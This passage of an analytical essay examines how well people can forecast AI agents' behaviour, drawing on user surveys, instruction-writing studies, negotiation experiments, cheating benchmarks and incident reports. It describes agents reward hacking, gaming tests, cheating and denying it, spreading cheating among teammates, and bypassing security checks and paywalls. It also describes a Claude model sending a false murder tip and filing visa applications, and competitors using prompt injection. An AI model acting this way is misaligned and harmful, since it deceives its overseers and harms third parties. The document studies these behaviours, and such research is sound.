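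Recognition has its own weaknesses. A vivid scenario may persuade people that something similar once happened to them, although the survey asked anyone who answered yes to describe the latest occasion. A more serious problem is that people can't recognise a failure they never noticed. Participants were more likely to report the kinds of failure they rated easier to notice, with a correlation of 0.46. Users can see flattery in the agent's reply, but a disabled security check may leave no visible trace. The figure of 5 in 17 could therefore mean that agents seldom bypass security controls or that users rarely notice when they do.

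The kinds of failure that participants rated most severe tended to be those they rated hardest to notice. Bypassing a security control had the highest average severity, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing private information, at 4.14.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who had not but could imagine it happening. The difference may reflect what they learned from the failure, but it could also come from how the question sorts people, because only those who noticed a failure can report it. Someone who didn't notice their agent switching off a security check would answer that this had never happened, and would be counted among those who only imagine it.

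If people who are asked what went wrong mention only a fraction of what they have seen, people who are asked what an agent will do next will probably also leave out much of what they consider likely. Researchers who want to measure foresight would therefore do better to ask how probable specific events are, such as the agent saving a file, sending a message or changing a setting. The questions should include some actions the agent is unlikely to take, because participants may otherwise treat each question as a hint about what it will do.

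### Why complaints give no rate of surprise

A rate of surprise is the number of runs that surprised their principals divided by the number of all runs. Reddit supplies neither number. Let N be the number of runs and u the probability that a run contains a particular kind of unforeseen action. If d is the probability that the principal notices it and r the probability that they then post about it, the expected number of posts is

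posts = N · u · d · r

A count of posts doesn't show how often agents do something unexpected unless we also know the number of runs, the share of these events that users notice, and the share of noticed events that they post about. The last two differ between kinds of action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a million runs agents get stuck in a loop 10,000 times and disable a security check 10,000 times. Users notice 90% of the loops and 10% of the disabled checks, and they post about 1% of the events they notice. Reddit will have 90 posts about loops and 10 about security checks, though both happened equally often.

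Mittal and colleagues warn that the posts can't be used to estimate how common failures are. Of the 163,487 posts, 4,367 (2.7%) described failures. This isn't the share of runs that failed, because many posts contain news, advice or questions, and someone may use an agent hundreds of times without writing about it.

Knowing the number of runs would still not be enough, because counting complaints doesn't show how often users were surprised. One Reddit user complained of having to "babysit" an agent because it so often strayed from the request, but by then the user had learned to predict this. The participant whose agent researched a whole talk was surprised but had nothing to complain about.

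The schedule file in the Virginia Tech study comes closer to giving a rate, because the researchers knew how many people had done the task. If OpenClaw saved the file every time, the file surprised at least 8 people in 20 runs, or 40%. With so few students, the share of similar students who would report this surprise could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. More may have been surprised, since students were asked only for the most confusing or risky part of the task. This rate is for one side effect, in one task, with one version of one agent, so it shouldn't be applied to agents in general.

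Mittal and colleagues also asked people who had experienced a failure what they did afterward. The most common lasting change, at 36% of those described, was to the instructions they gave their agents. One participant, for instance, began to state what was outside the scope of each task.

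## Goals, rules and long specifications as instructions

People often change their instructions after an agent disappoints them. They can give it a goal, give it rules, or describe the whole job in detail. Each kind of instruction leaves the agent different choices, which people have to predict.

### One errand, written three ways

Suppose someone wants an agent to sell an old bicycle online. They could write a goal: "Sell my bicycle by Sunday for as much as you can." They could write rules: "Ask for $200. Accept the first offer of $150 or more. Say nothing untrue." Or they could write a specification, which repeats the rules and adds a page about the bicycle's condition, which website to use, how to answer common questions and where the buyer must collect the bicycle.

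| Possible action | Goal | Rules | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $150 from the first bidder | Open | Required | Required |
| Invents a rival buyer to push up the price | Open | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Offers to deliver the bicycle | Open | Open | Forbidden |
| Agrees to take half the money next month | Open | Open | Open |

The owner was thinking about money when writing the rules, so they left out delivery. None of the three versions covers payment in instalments, and the owner may not notice until a buyer suggests paying that way.

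A choice that an instruction leaves open can still be easy to predict. Let P(a | x) be the probability that the agent takes action a when its instruction is x. Someone who knows these probabilities and has to name one action should name the likeliest, and will be right with probability

maxₐ P(a | x)

Suppose the goal allows the agent to advertise on any of eight websites, but it picks the same one in 93% of runs. An owner who knows this can predict the choice correctly 93% of the time. If a rule instead limits the agent to two websites and it picks each half the time at random, nobody can expect to predict the choice correctly more than 50% of the time. Forbidding an action makes the agent easier to predict only if the agent might otherwise have taken that action, or if the owner might have expected it to.

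### Reporting dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared several forms of instruction in a task that tempted people to cheat. In the first study, 597 US participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for every point reported, whether or not the report was true. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35 out of a possible 60.

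A control group reported the rolls directly. The others instructed a simple program to report for them. Some wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose one of three sets of training examples, in which the reports were always true, sometimes too high, or always six. The rest set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

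| How people reported | Share who chose honesty | What they could work out in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% | Every report |
| By writing rules | About 75% | Every report |
| By choosing examples | About 50% | The general pattern |
| By setting a goal | About 15% | Every report at the ends of the dial, less in between |

The last column follows from the descriptions of the programs in Köbis and colleagues' methods. The rule-based program did exactly what its author had written. The trained program made random adjustments, and it did not always report sixes even when every report in its training examples was a six. The program with the dial had a target total between 35 and 60, and changed randomly chosen rolls until it reached that total. Someone who chose a middle position could predict that some reports would be false, but not which ones.

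In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could choose to report for themselves instead. About half delegated, and they were honest at nearly the same rates as in the first study.

The 15% figure needs some care because only one end of the dial counted as honest. Moving it one position from that end counted as partial cheating, and people choosing at random would have appeared honest one time in seven, or 14%. The result held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, so it doesn't depend on the original labels. But part of the difference between the rates may come from how many dishonest options each method offered.

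Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has asked for a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the machine chose the method. The falling rates of honesty fit this explanation, but other results from the same project fit it less well. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the method was vague, but this didn't happen. They also found no clear pattern in participants' answers about feelings such as guilt.

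In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which let them hint at what they wanted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". But by the participants' own account, only about 25% of the instructions asked for any cheating, about the same as with explicit rules.

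If the explanation is right, someone who gives a vague instruction may still predict accurately what the machine will do. A person who sets the dial to maximum profit may know that the machine will report ten sixes. If asked for a forecast, that person might give a false one to avoid admitting it.

### Whether the principals predicted the machine

In the first two studies, nobody asked the principals what their program would report. A separate group looked at the three sets of training examples, and their most common expectation for each was correct. This shows the examples were understandable, but not how many people misread them.

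The later studies came closer to testing whether people can predict what their agent will report, because principals stated, after writing their instructions, what they had intended it to report. Köbis and colleagues used these answers to classify the instructions as honest or dishonest, and to pay human agents whose reports matched them. They did not score the answers as forecasts, but one of their experiments contains enough information to try this.

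In that experiment, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. Each wrote one instruction for a person and one for an AI, and language models carried out both.

| What the principal intended | Instructions | AI declared everything | AI declared part | AI declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare everything | 1,083 | 94% | 4% | 1% |
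| Declare part | 162 | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Declare nothing | 145 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

The AI did what the principal intended about 83% of the time. Predicting full honesty for every instruction would have been right about 84% of the time, because most people asked for honesty and got it. Intentions were the least reliable guide when people wanted partial cheating, where the AI's behaviour matched them in only 30% of cases. These people may have worded their requests so mildly that the models did not recognise them as requests for dishonesty.

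These percentages are only an indirect measure of how well people predict their agents' behaviour. A principal could ask an AI to evade tax, expect it to refuse, and be right. The agent's operator can also change the outcome with an instruction that the principal never sees. In the die-roll task, for example, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating when the researchers added a reminder about honesty to its hidden standing instructions, but three newer models mostly kept cheating.

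### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

People tend to prefer long specifications when they hand large projects to AI. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) reports on 16 professionals who had adopted AI early. Each wrote two specifications for the same long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The colleague's version gave the purpose and left room to explore, while the AI's version gave detailed steps meant to prevent any deviation.

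One participant was looking for new product opportunities. They gave the AI everything they gave the colleague, plus rules about tone and an instruction to report daily on five points, such as what it had learned and where it was stuck.

Participants gave several reasons for writing more rigidly to the AI than to a colleague. They thought the AI would take a request literally and miss its intent, while a colleague would infer what they meant. They expected it to "steamroll" ahead when it should stop and think, so they wrote compulsory pauses into their instructions. They also felt they had to explain the background to their project, whereas they would have hired a colleague who already knew the field.

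Participants wrote some of the extra length because they worried much less about taking up an AI's reading time than a colleague's, not because they distrusted the AI. One said they would not hand a person 5,000 files. A long specification therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its author finds the AI hard to predict.

Petridis and colleagues wanted to study how people write specifications, so nobody ran them. The participants drew on their experience with AI and might be right that rigid instructions produce fewer surprises, but the study did not test this. Their beliefs may also be out of date, since people could keep spelling everything out from habit after newer models no longer need it.

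Even long requests can leave out things people want. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, collected 12,000 conversations between people and chatbots. They inferred from each person's later messages what that person had wanted from the first answer but not received. They found an average of 2.91 of these unmet expectations per conversation, even though the opening requests averaged 366 tokens, or very roughly 270 English words.

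Li and colleagues also had models predict these expectations from the opening request alone. Even with ten predictions per request, the best model covered only a limited part of the expectations. In a separate test, six models answered the requests, and GPT-4o scored highest, at 2.72 on a scale from 1 (expectation not met at all) to 5 (fully met).

These results probably understate how well current AI performs. GPT-4o was old by 2026, and the other five models were small. Li and colleagues also kept only conversations in which people had asked for something more, so the average of 2.91 doesn't apply to requests in general. But the conversations do show that people state some requirements only in later messages. They may have taken a requirement for granted at first, in which case a more careful instruction could have included it. Or they may have thought of it only after seeing the answer,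 so writing the first instruction more carefully wouldn't have helped.

### Instructions for agents that bargain

Bargaining is a useful test of instructions because the result is a price and everyone can have the same goal. In late 2025, Imas, Lee and Misra (*Agentic Interactions*) had people write instructions for agents that would buy or sell a used Toyota Camry. If talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000. A deal at $19,500 would gain the seller $1,500 and the buyer $2,500. Participants wrote instructions for both roles, earned more when their agents gained more, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

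The results varied widely, although everybody had the same goal. Measured personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical summary of each instruction's text explained 63%. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, gives 73% for everything tied to the individual author. The agents did not know who had written their instructions, so differences between authors must have reached them through the text.

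These percentages describe shares of variance, and they leave more uncertainty than they seem to. If R² is the share explained and σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, the typical error that remains is

σ · √(1 − R²)

Suppose prices have a standard deviation of $1,000. A forecaster who explained 63% of the variance would still have a typical error of about $610, and one who explained 73% would have a typical error of about $520.

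Still, chance seems to account for less of the variation than the instructions do, so a principal could in principle predict some of it. The percentages don't show whether principals actually do, because they come from statistical models fitted to the outcomes of many negotiations. A principal sees only their own instruction and a few practice runs.

A few practice runs may not teach people much about how well their instructions work. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for bargaining agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a flat and a job. The organisers simulated the competition at different sizes to decide how many negotiations they needed. Each agent typically had to play 100 to 200 negotiations before the same instruction won the competition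 in at least 95% of simulations. Someone who tries two drafts five times each could therefore easily prefer the worse one.

The effect of an instruction could also change during a negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate how warm each instruction was. Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often but got less from the deals they made. A forecast has to combine the two effects:

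expected gain = P(deal) × average gain when there is a deal

In a made-up example where failed negotiations score zero, a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and averages 45 points per deal, or 40.5 points per negotiation. A colder agent reaches a deal 70% of the time and averages 52 points per deal, or 36.4 per negotiation. Someone who looked only at completed deals would think the colder agent was better. In the competition's job and flat negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues, warm agents earned more overall.

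The outcome also depends on the instructions someone else gave the opposing agent. Some competitors used prompt injection, inserting text designed to make the opposing agent follow new orders. A person who had tested their own instructions only against ordinary opponents would have had little reason to expect this.

*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that instructions had a much smaller effect. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how it should bargain, then traded on their behalf for a week without checking back. Some asked for a friendly approach, and others told Claude to start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Once the researchers accounted for those, an aggressive style had no statistically significant effect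 on sales or prices.

The model mattered more than the instructions. The researchers ran the market four times with the same instructions, and in two of the runs they randomly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

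This seems to contradict Imas and colleagues, who found that changing the model made little difference. But their participants wrote a full bargaining strategy for one product, while Anthropic's participants answered questions for less than ten minutes and mostly varied the tone of their instructions. Anthropic's experiment had only 69 people, so it could also have missed a modest effect of tone. Both results are compatible with the view that content, such as an asking price or a plan for making concessions, affects an outcome more than a request to be tough. If so, people who rely on tone to direct their agents may overestimate its effect.

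### Agents that ask first

An agent can fill a gap in its instructions by asking the principal. This can help the principal predict what the agent will do, both now and later. Their answer settles the open choice, and they learn from the question what they left out and can include it next time.

Asking has a cost, so an agent should not ask about everything. Suppose it thinks its best guess is right with probability p. If a wrong guess would cost the principal L and an interruption costs c, it should ask when

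(1 − p) · L > c

Suppose a buyer will pay $170 for the bicycle if the owner delivers it, and the agent is 80% sure the owner would refuse. If a mistake would cost the owner $40, guessing has an expected cost of $8, so it's better to ask a question that takes $5 worth of the owner's attention. If the agent were 95% sure, guessing would have an expected cost of only $2, and it should decline the offer without asking. So the owner can't predict whether the agent will ask without some idea of how sure it will be.

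This rule fails when an agent is sure and wrong, or doesn't notice that there is a choice to make. Anthropic's December 2025 experiment shows how this can happen even with an agent that asks questions. Claude interviewed every participant beforehand and correctly worked out one participant's taste, but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. One more question would have prevented the purchase, but the design did not allow the agent to consult him after the interview.

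Li and colleagues' results suggest that this problem is general. A model that can't guess what people will want from its answer is also unlikely to know which questions to ask. People don't always know what they have left out either, as one of the first-time users in the 2025 study of Operator and Manus pointed out. Showing people something concrete may work better than asking them in the abstract. Petridis and colleagues propose that an AI produce a rough draft of the result, so that its user can discover what they want, and check in when it meets an ambiguity. (Plans shown for approval are a related idea, with problems of their own.)

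The professionals in their study wanted an AI that would question unclear goals and push back before starting. But developers have trained models to follow instructions, and users have learned to expect work to begin as soon as they submit a request. The Apple employees who disagreed about the trip to Springfield would presumably also disagree about how many questions an agent should ask. An agent that always asked questions in stated circumstances would at least be predictable, even to people who found it annoying.

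### Whether to write more

The best argument for a longer instruction is that it can replace a guess with a rule. A seller who writes that the buyer must collect the bicycle no longer has to guess whether the agent will offer to deliver it. Writing the instruction may also improve the principal's forecasts by making them think through what could happen, even if the agent would have behaved the same way without it. The 63% that Imas and colleagues traced to the text of the instructions shows that wording can matter a great deal, but not that longer instructions make an agent's behavior easier to predict.

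Longer specifications create more opportunities for rules to conflict. A list of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, or 45 for 10 rules and 780 for 40. The professional looking for product opportunities told the AI to be creative and make unexpected connections, but also never to make assumptions. A colleague would probably understand what that meant, whereas the person writing for an AI has to predict which instruction it will follow when it has an interesting idea and no evidence for it.

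The agent may also lose part of a long instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did when compaction removed her rule, or disobey a part it has read. The principal may forget much of the instruction too, since few people will reread ten pages before every task. A forecast based on half-remembered rules may be worse than one based on three rules the principal remembers fully.

Adding detail can also make little difference. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the descriptions Claude wrote were much longer than people's own prompts but hardly any better. Detail might help more in a project with many kinds of choice.

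O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* argues that a moderately detailed specification takes the least effort overall for most software work. With too little detail, the developer spends the time saved on correcting the results. A complete formal specification takes a lot of effort to write, but much of it can take the form of tests that a computer runs, and a test checks the same condition every time. This gives tests an advantage over a paragraph of advice, because the author can predict that work that fails them will be noticed. Tests still cover only what their author thought of, and many errands, such as writing a tactful email, have no obvious test.

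A general instruction may handle cases nobody thought of better than another page of detail would. The bicycle's owner could add, "Ask me before you agree to anything these rules don't cover." That would apply to the buyer who wants to pay next month, and to offers the owner could never have listed. The owner could then predict that the agent will stop and ask, without knowing what the question will be. The prediction will be right only if the agent recognises that a case is new and follows the instruction.

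## Agents that depart from clear instructions

A bicycle owner who tells an agent "Say nothing untrue" can reasonably predict that it won't invent a rival buyer. If it does, it has departed from the instruction, and the owner couldn't have foreseen this by reading the instruction more closely.

People can still forecast how often an agent will depart from clear instructions by looking at how often it has done so before. User reports, such as the 3,607 in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, can't supply that rate because the total number of runs is unknown. Researchers therefore run the agent a known number of times in a test and record what it does.

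### One test item from start to finish

To build such a test, researchers need a task, a rule that gets in the way of the task, a simulated environment where mistakes harm nobody, and a check that covers the agent's actions as well as the result.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programming teams keep generated files for reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the wording and the other numbers in the following version are invented.

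The instruction is: "Free at least 8,000 MB in the shared cache. Don't delete anything another team is using. If you can't free enough, file a report saying how much you freed." The researchers put 40 old, unused files totaling 3,000 MB in the cache, along with a 9,100 MB file and a log showing that another team opened that file that morning. The agent therefore can't free 8,000 MB without breaking the rule. It should delete the 40 old files and report that it fell short.

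The agent first lists the files by size, which shows that deleting the largest would be enough. It could then act in several ways.

| What the agent does | Frees 8,000 MB | Spares the other team's file | Reports truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the old files and reports 3,000 MB | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the large file and files no report | Yes | No | No report needed |
| Deletes the old files and reports 8,000 MB | No | Yes | No |

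Only the first run follows the instruction, but a check that measured free space alone would fail it and pass the second. A program can catch the second run by comparing the agent's deletions with a list of protected files, and the third by comparing the number in the report with the space actually freed.

The program can't detect whether the agent read the log before deleting the large file. An agent that didn't read it was careless, while one that read it and deleted the file anyway knew it was breaking the rule. Both departed from the instruction and deleted the other team's file, but a principal would want to respond to them differently. Telling the agent to check the log might prevent the careless deletion.

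Many tasks have no list of protected files to compare against, so researchers ask people or language models to judge the record of the run. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both kinds of judge can be unreliable. It instead plants a shortcut in each of its programming and command-line tasks so that a program can detect whether the agent took it. It also varies how much the instruction reveals about the shortcut. This matters because principals can forbid by name only the shortcuts they have thought of, and they need to know whether a general warning covers the rest.

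ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark from 2025, detects cheating without a judge. It alters the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by disregarding the specification, so every pass counts as cheating. In one version, where a test required a slightly wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. That model was over a year old by December 2026, and the figure doesn't measure how agents behave in ordinary programming, where tests and specifications mostly agree.

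### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan's more recent *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 20 models for cheating in 25 scenarios, which Faisal says are set in 11 environments. It repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with how its work is scored, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, then averages the 25 shares.

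The table gives seven of the scores, three of them from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If the chance of cheating in one run is d, and runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in k runs is 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ. The last column gives this chance for k = 20.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 20 runs |
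|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a principal who wants to forecast cheating first needs to know which model the agent runs on. Knowing the developer is not enough, since Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Someone who relied on Gemini 4 Neon and then switched to a cheaper model could badly misjudge how likely the agent is to cheat on the same errand.

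An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. An agent that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 0.8%. Most users would face no risk, but anyone whose task resembled the one bad scenario would face a 20% risk that they couldn't infer from the average.

The test scores don't measure how often agents depart from instructions in everyday use, for two reasons. An agent can cheat only when a task gives it an opportunity, and many everyday tasks don't. An agent can also defeat a goal's purpose without breaking any stated rule, which means it has filled a gap badly rather than departed from a clear instruction. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an agent will do with a particular person's inbox.

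Government testers have found cheating too. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had given cybersecurity tasks cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That finding is weak on its own, because a model that cheats in only 1% of runs has a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 300 runs. Most of the models also would not admit to cheating when asked, which is more troubling for anyone trying to learn an agent's habits.

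### Nine times out of ten, eight times over

The same agent with the same task may stay within bounds in one run and exceed them in the next. In another evaluation by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's intended scope, affecting real people and organisations.

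The agent departed from its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, someone who tried it five times would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even with 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 35%. A principal who has watched 20 clean runs can't be sure of the rate either, because an agent that departs in 14% of runs would still produce 20 clean ones about one time in twenty.

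People who use an agent every day care less about whether it can do a job than about whether it will do it properly each time. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance that all of k runs at a task succeed. It should not be confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight of eight runs. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds, is almost 100%. Pass@8 is the more useful figure for someone who can review eight attempts and keep the best, but not for someone whose agent emails customers, because a failed run can reach a customer before anyone reviews it.

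To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, and average it over the tasks:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if nine of ten runs succeed and k = 2, then 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failures, which gives 80%.

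The measure comes from τ-bench, a test that the company Sierra released in 2024. An agent plays a customer service representative for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for changing orders and bookings. The airline's policy, for instance, says that passengers can't change the cheapest class of ticket. After the conversation, a program compares the booking database with the correct version. If the customer pleads and the agent changes the ticket anyway, the two don't match and the agent fails.

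The principal in this test is the company, and the agent must follow the company's standing rules even when a customer wants something else. An agent can also fail by misunderstanding the customer or making a slip, so the failure rate is higher than the rate at which agents depart from the rules.

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single run and about 25% in all of eight runs, a measure called pass^8. The agent was much more consistent than you would expect from its average, since independent runs with a 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of about 2% (0.61⁸). People still often cite the drop from 61% to 25% as a collapse.

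The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Take an agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the rest. Its average is 90%, but its pass^8 is

½ · 1⁸ + ½ · 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.58

and not 0.43. If it always succeeded at nine tasks in ten and always failed at the tenth, its pass^8 would be 90%. In general, the average of pᵏ over tasks is at least as large as the average of p raised to the power k, and the two are equal only when every task is equally hard. The 43% is therefore the worst case for an agent that averages 90%, as long as repeated runs of any one task are independent.

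Scores have risen a great deal since then. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. At that rate, if each task were run eight times, the model would complete at least about 90% of them every time.

Uneven difficulty across tasks mostly helps people predict what their agent will do. If an agent has kept to the rules on the same weekly errand for months, that errand is probably easy for it, and the next run is likely to go the same way. But that record is weak evidence about how the agent will handle a new errand. Summer Yue's agent, for example, had an easy task in her small test inbox but a harder one in her real inbox.

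Repeated runs of one task can also depend on each other. A change to a website's layout or an update to the model affects every later run. Runs can also affect each other when agents read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tests this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on problems in teams and shared a record of their submissions. They could cheat by submitting work that passed an automatic check without solving the problem.

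When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. That rose to 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, about the same as with an empty record. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of those agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

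In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agent with a one in ten chance of having a cheating neighbour would have an overall risk of 0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.2%, which is not its risk in either situation. Eight agents that share a record are likely to behave alike, so multiplying their separate chances gives the wrong probability that all of them will cheat or that none will. Vaid's agents had a clear opening to cheat and a stated incentive to use it, so the percentages will not apply to other work. But the experiments changed only what agents had seen, so they are good evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

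To predict what a team of agents will do with a large job, a principal would therefore need to know what the agents will read from one another. As with compaction, the principal doesn't write this text, and it doesn't exist yet when they make their forecast.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, appeared to send a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department's website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and described seeing a person who matched the description near the street named on the page, although it had seen nobody. It also asked the police to get in touch.

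ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes an internal exercise at Anthropic in which a model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything "destructive", but Anthropic said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". One of the pages had a form for tips, which the model filled in and sent.

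The police website marked the tip as spam, and no homicide detective ever received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable.

Whether this was a departure depends on how one reads "destructive". An invented witness statement in a murder case could waste detectives' time or point them at an innocent person, so many people would say the rule covered it. Others would take the word to mean deleting or damaging something. Anthropic says the instructions left forms open, so the case is at least partly one of underspecification, like the bicycle owner's rules, which covered money but not delivery.

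Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted this particular tip, because the pages were random and the model chose its own tasks. But they could have foreseen that a model let loose on random pages would come across forms that real people read. A small chance per page adds up over a large exercise. To put invented numbers on it, say the model visits 50,000 pages, one page in 5,000 has a form where a false entry could do harm, and the model submits such a form one time in five. The chance of trouble on any one page is 0.004%, so someone who forecasts that a given run will be harmless is almost certainly right. For the whole exercise, the expected number of harmful submissions is two, and the chance of at least one is

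1 − (1 − 0.00004)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The people who set up an exercise like this are answerable for all of its runs together, so they need the second forecast.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

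Most of these cases follow a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Often a website's owner or a tool's designer had put the obstacle there, and the principal may not have mentioned it in the instructions. A principal who knows about persistence can foresee that trouble is likely in tasks that turn out to be impossible by permitted means, such as the shared cache task and everything in ImpossibleBench.

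Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the test tasks had stated more clearly what the target was, which actions were allowed and where the network boundary was. It adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it can't rely on better wording alone. Both points seem right, though the first is a judgement made in hindsight. Rerunning the same tasks with clearer instructions would test that first point.

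These cases don't show how often agents depart from clear instructions. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found, how many records it had reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared. Most of the cases were found in a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later widened to other runs with internet access. That order affects which cases turned up first, and the review was still going on when the report appeared.

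In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic's tests had led to 20 visa applications on a US government website. Officials had not processed any of them by the time of the discovery. One application dated from May and the other 19 from August. If the runs had been independent and equally risky throughout, such an uneven split would be very unlikely. It is more plausible that the August applications had a common cause, such as one test that the company ran many times that month.

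In response to the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. This makes one prediction easy, because a model without internet access can't submit a tip through a police website, just as an agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't change it.

### Departure rates without forecasts

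All of these tests compare an agent's actions with its instruction or with the limits of its task. Nobody asked a principal beforehand what the agent would do, so a departure rate doesn't measure how well people can predict their agents. An agent can depart from its instructions often and still be predictable. Someone who gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a task like Gray Swan's, and puts the chance of cheating at 63%, has forecast well. Someone who knows equally little about GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, and assumes that agents never cheat, will be off by less than one percentage point with Astra and by 51 points with Grok.

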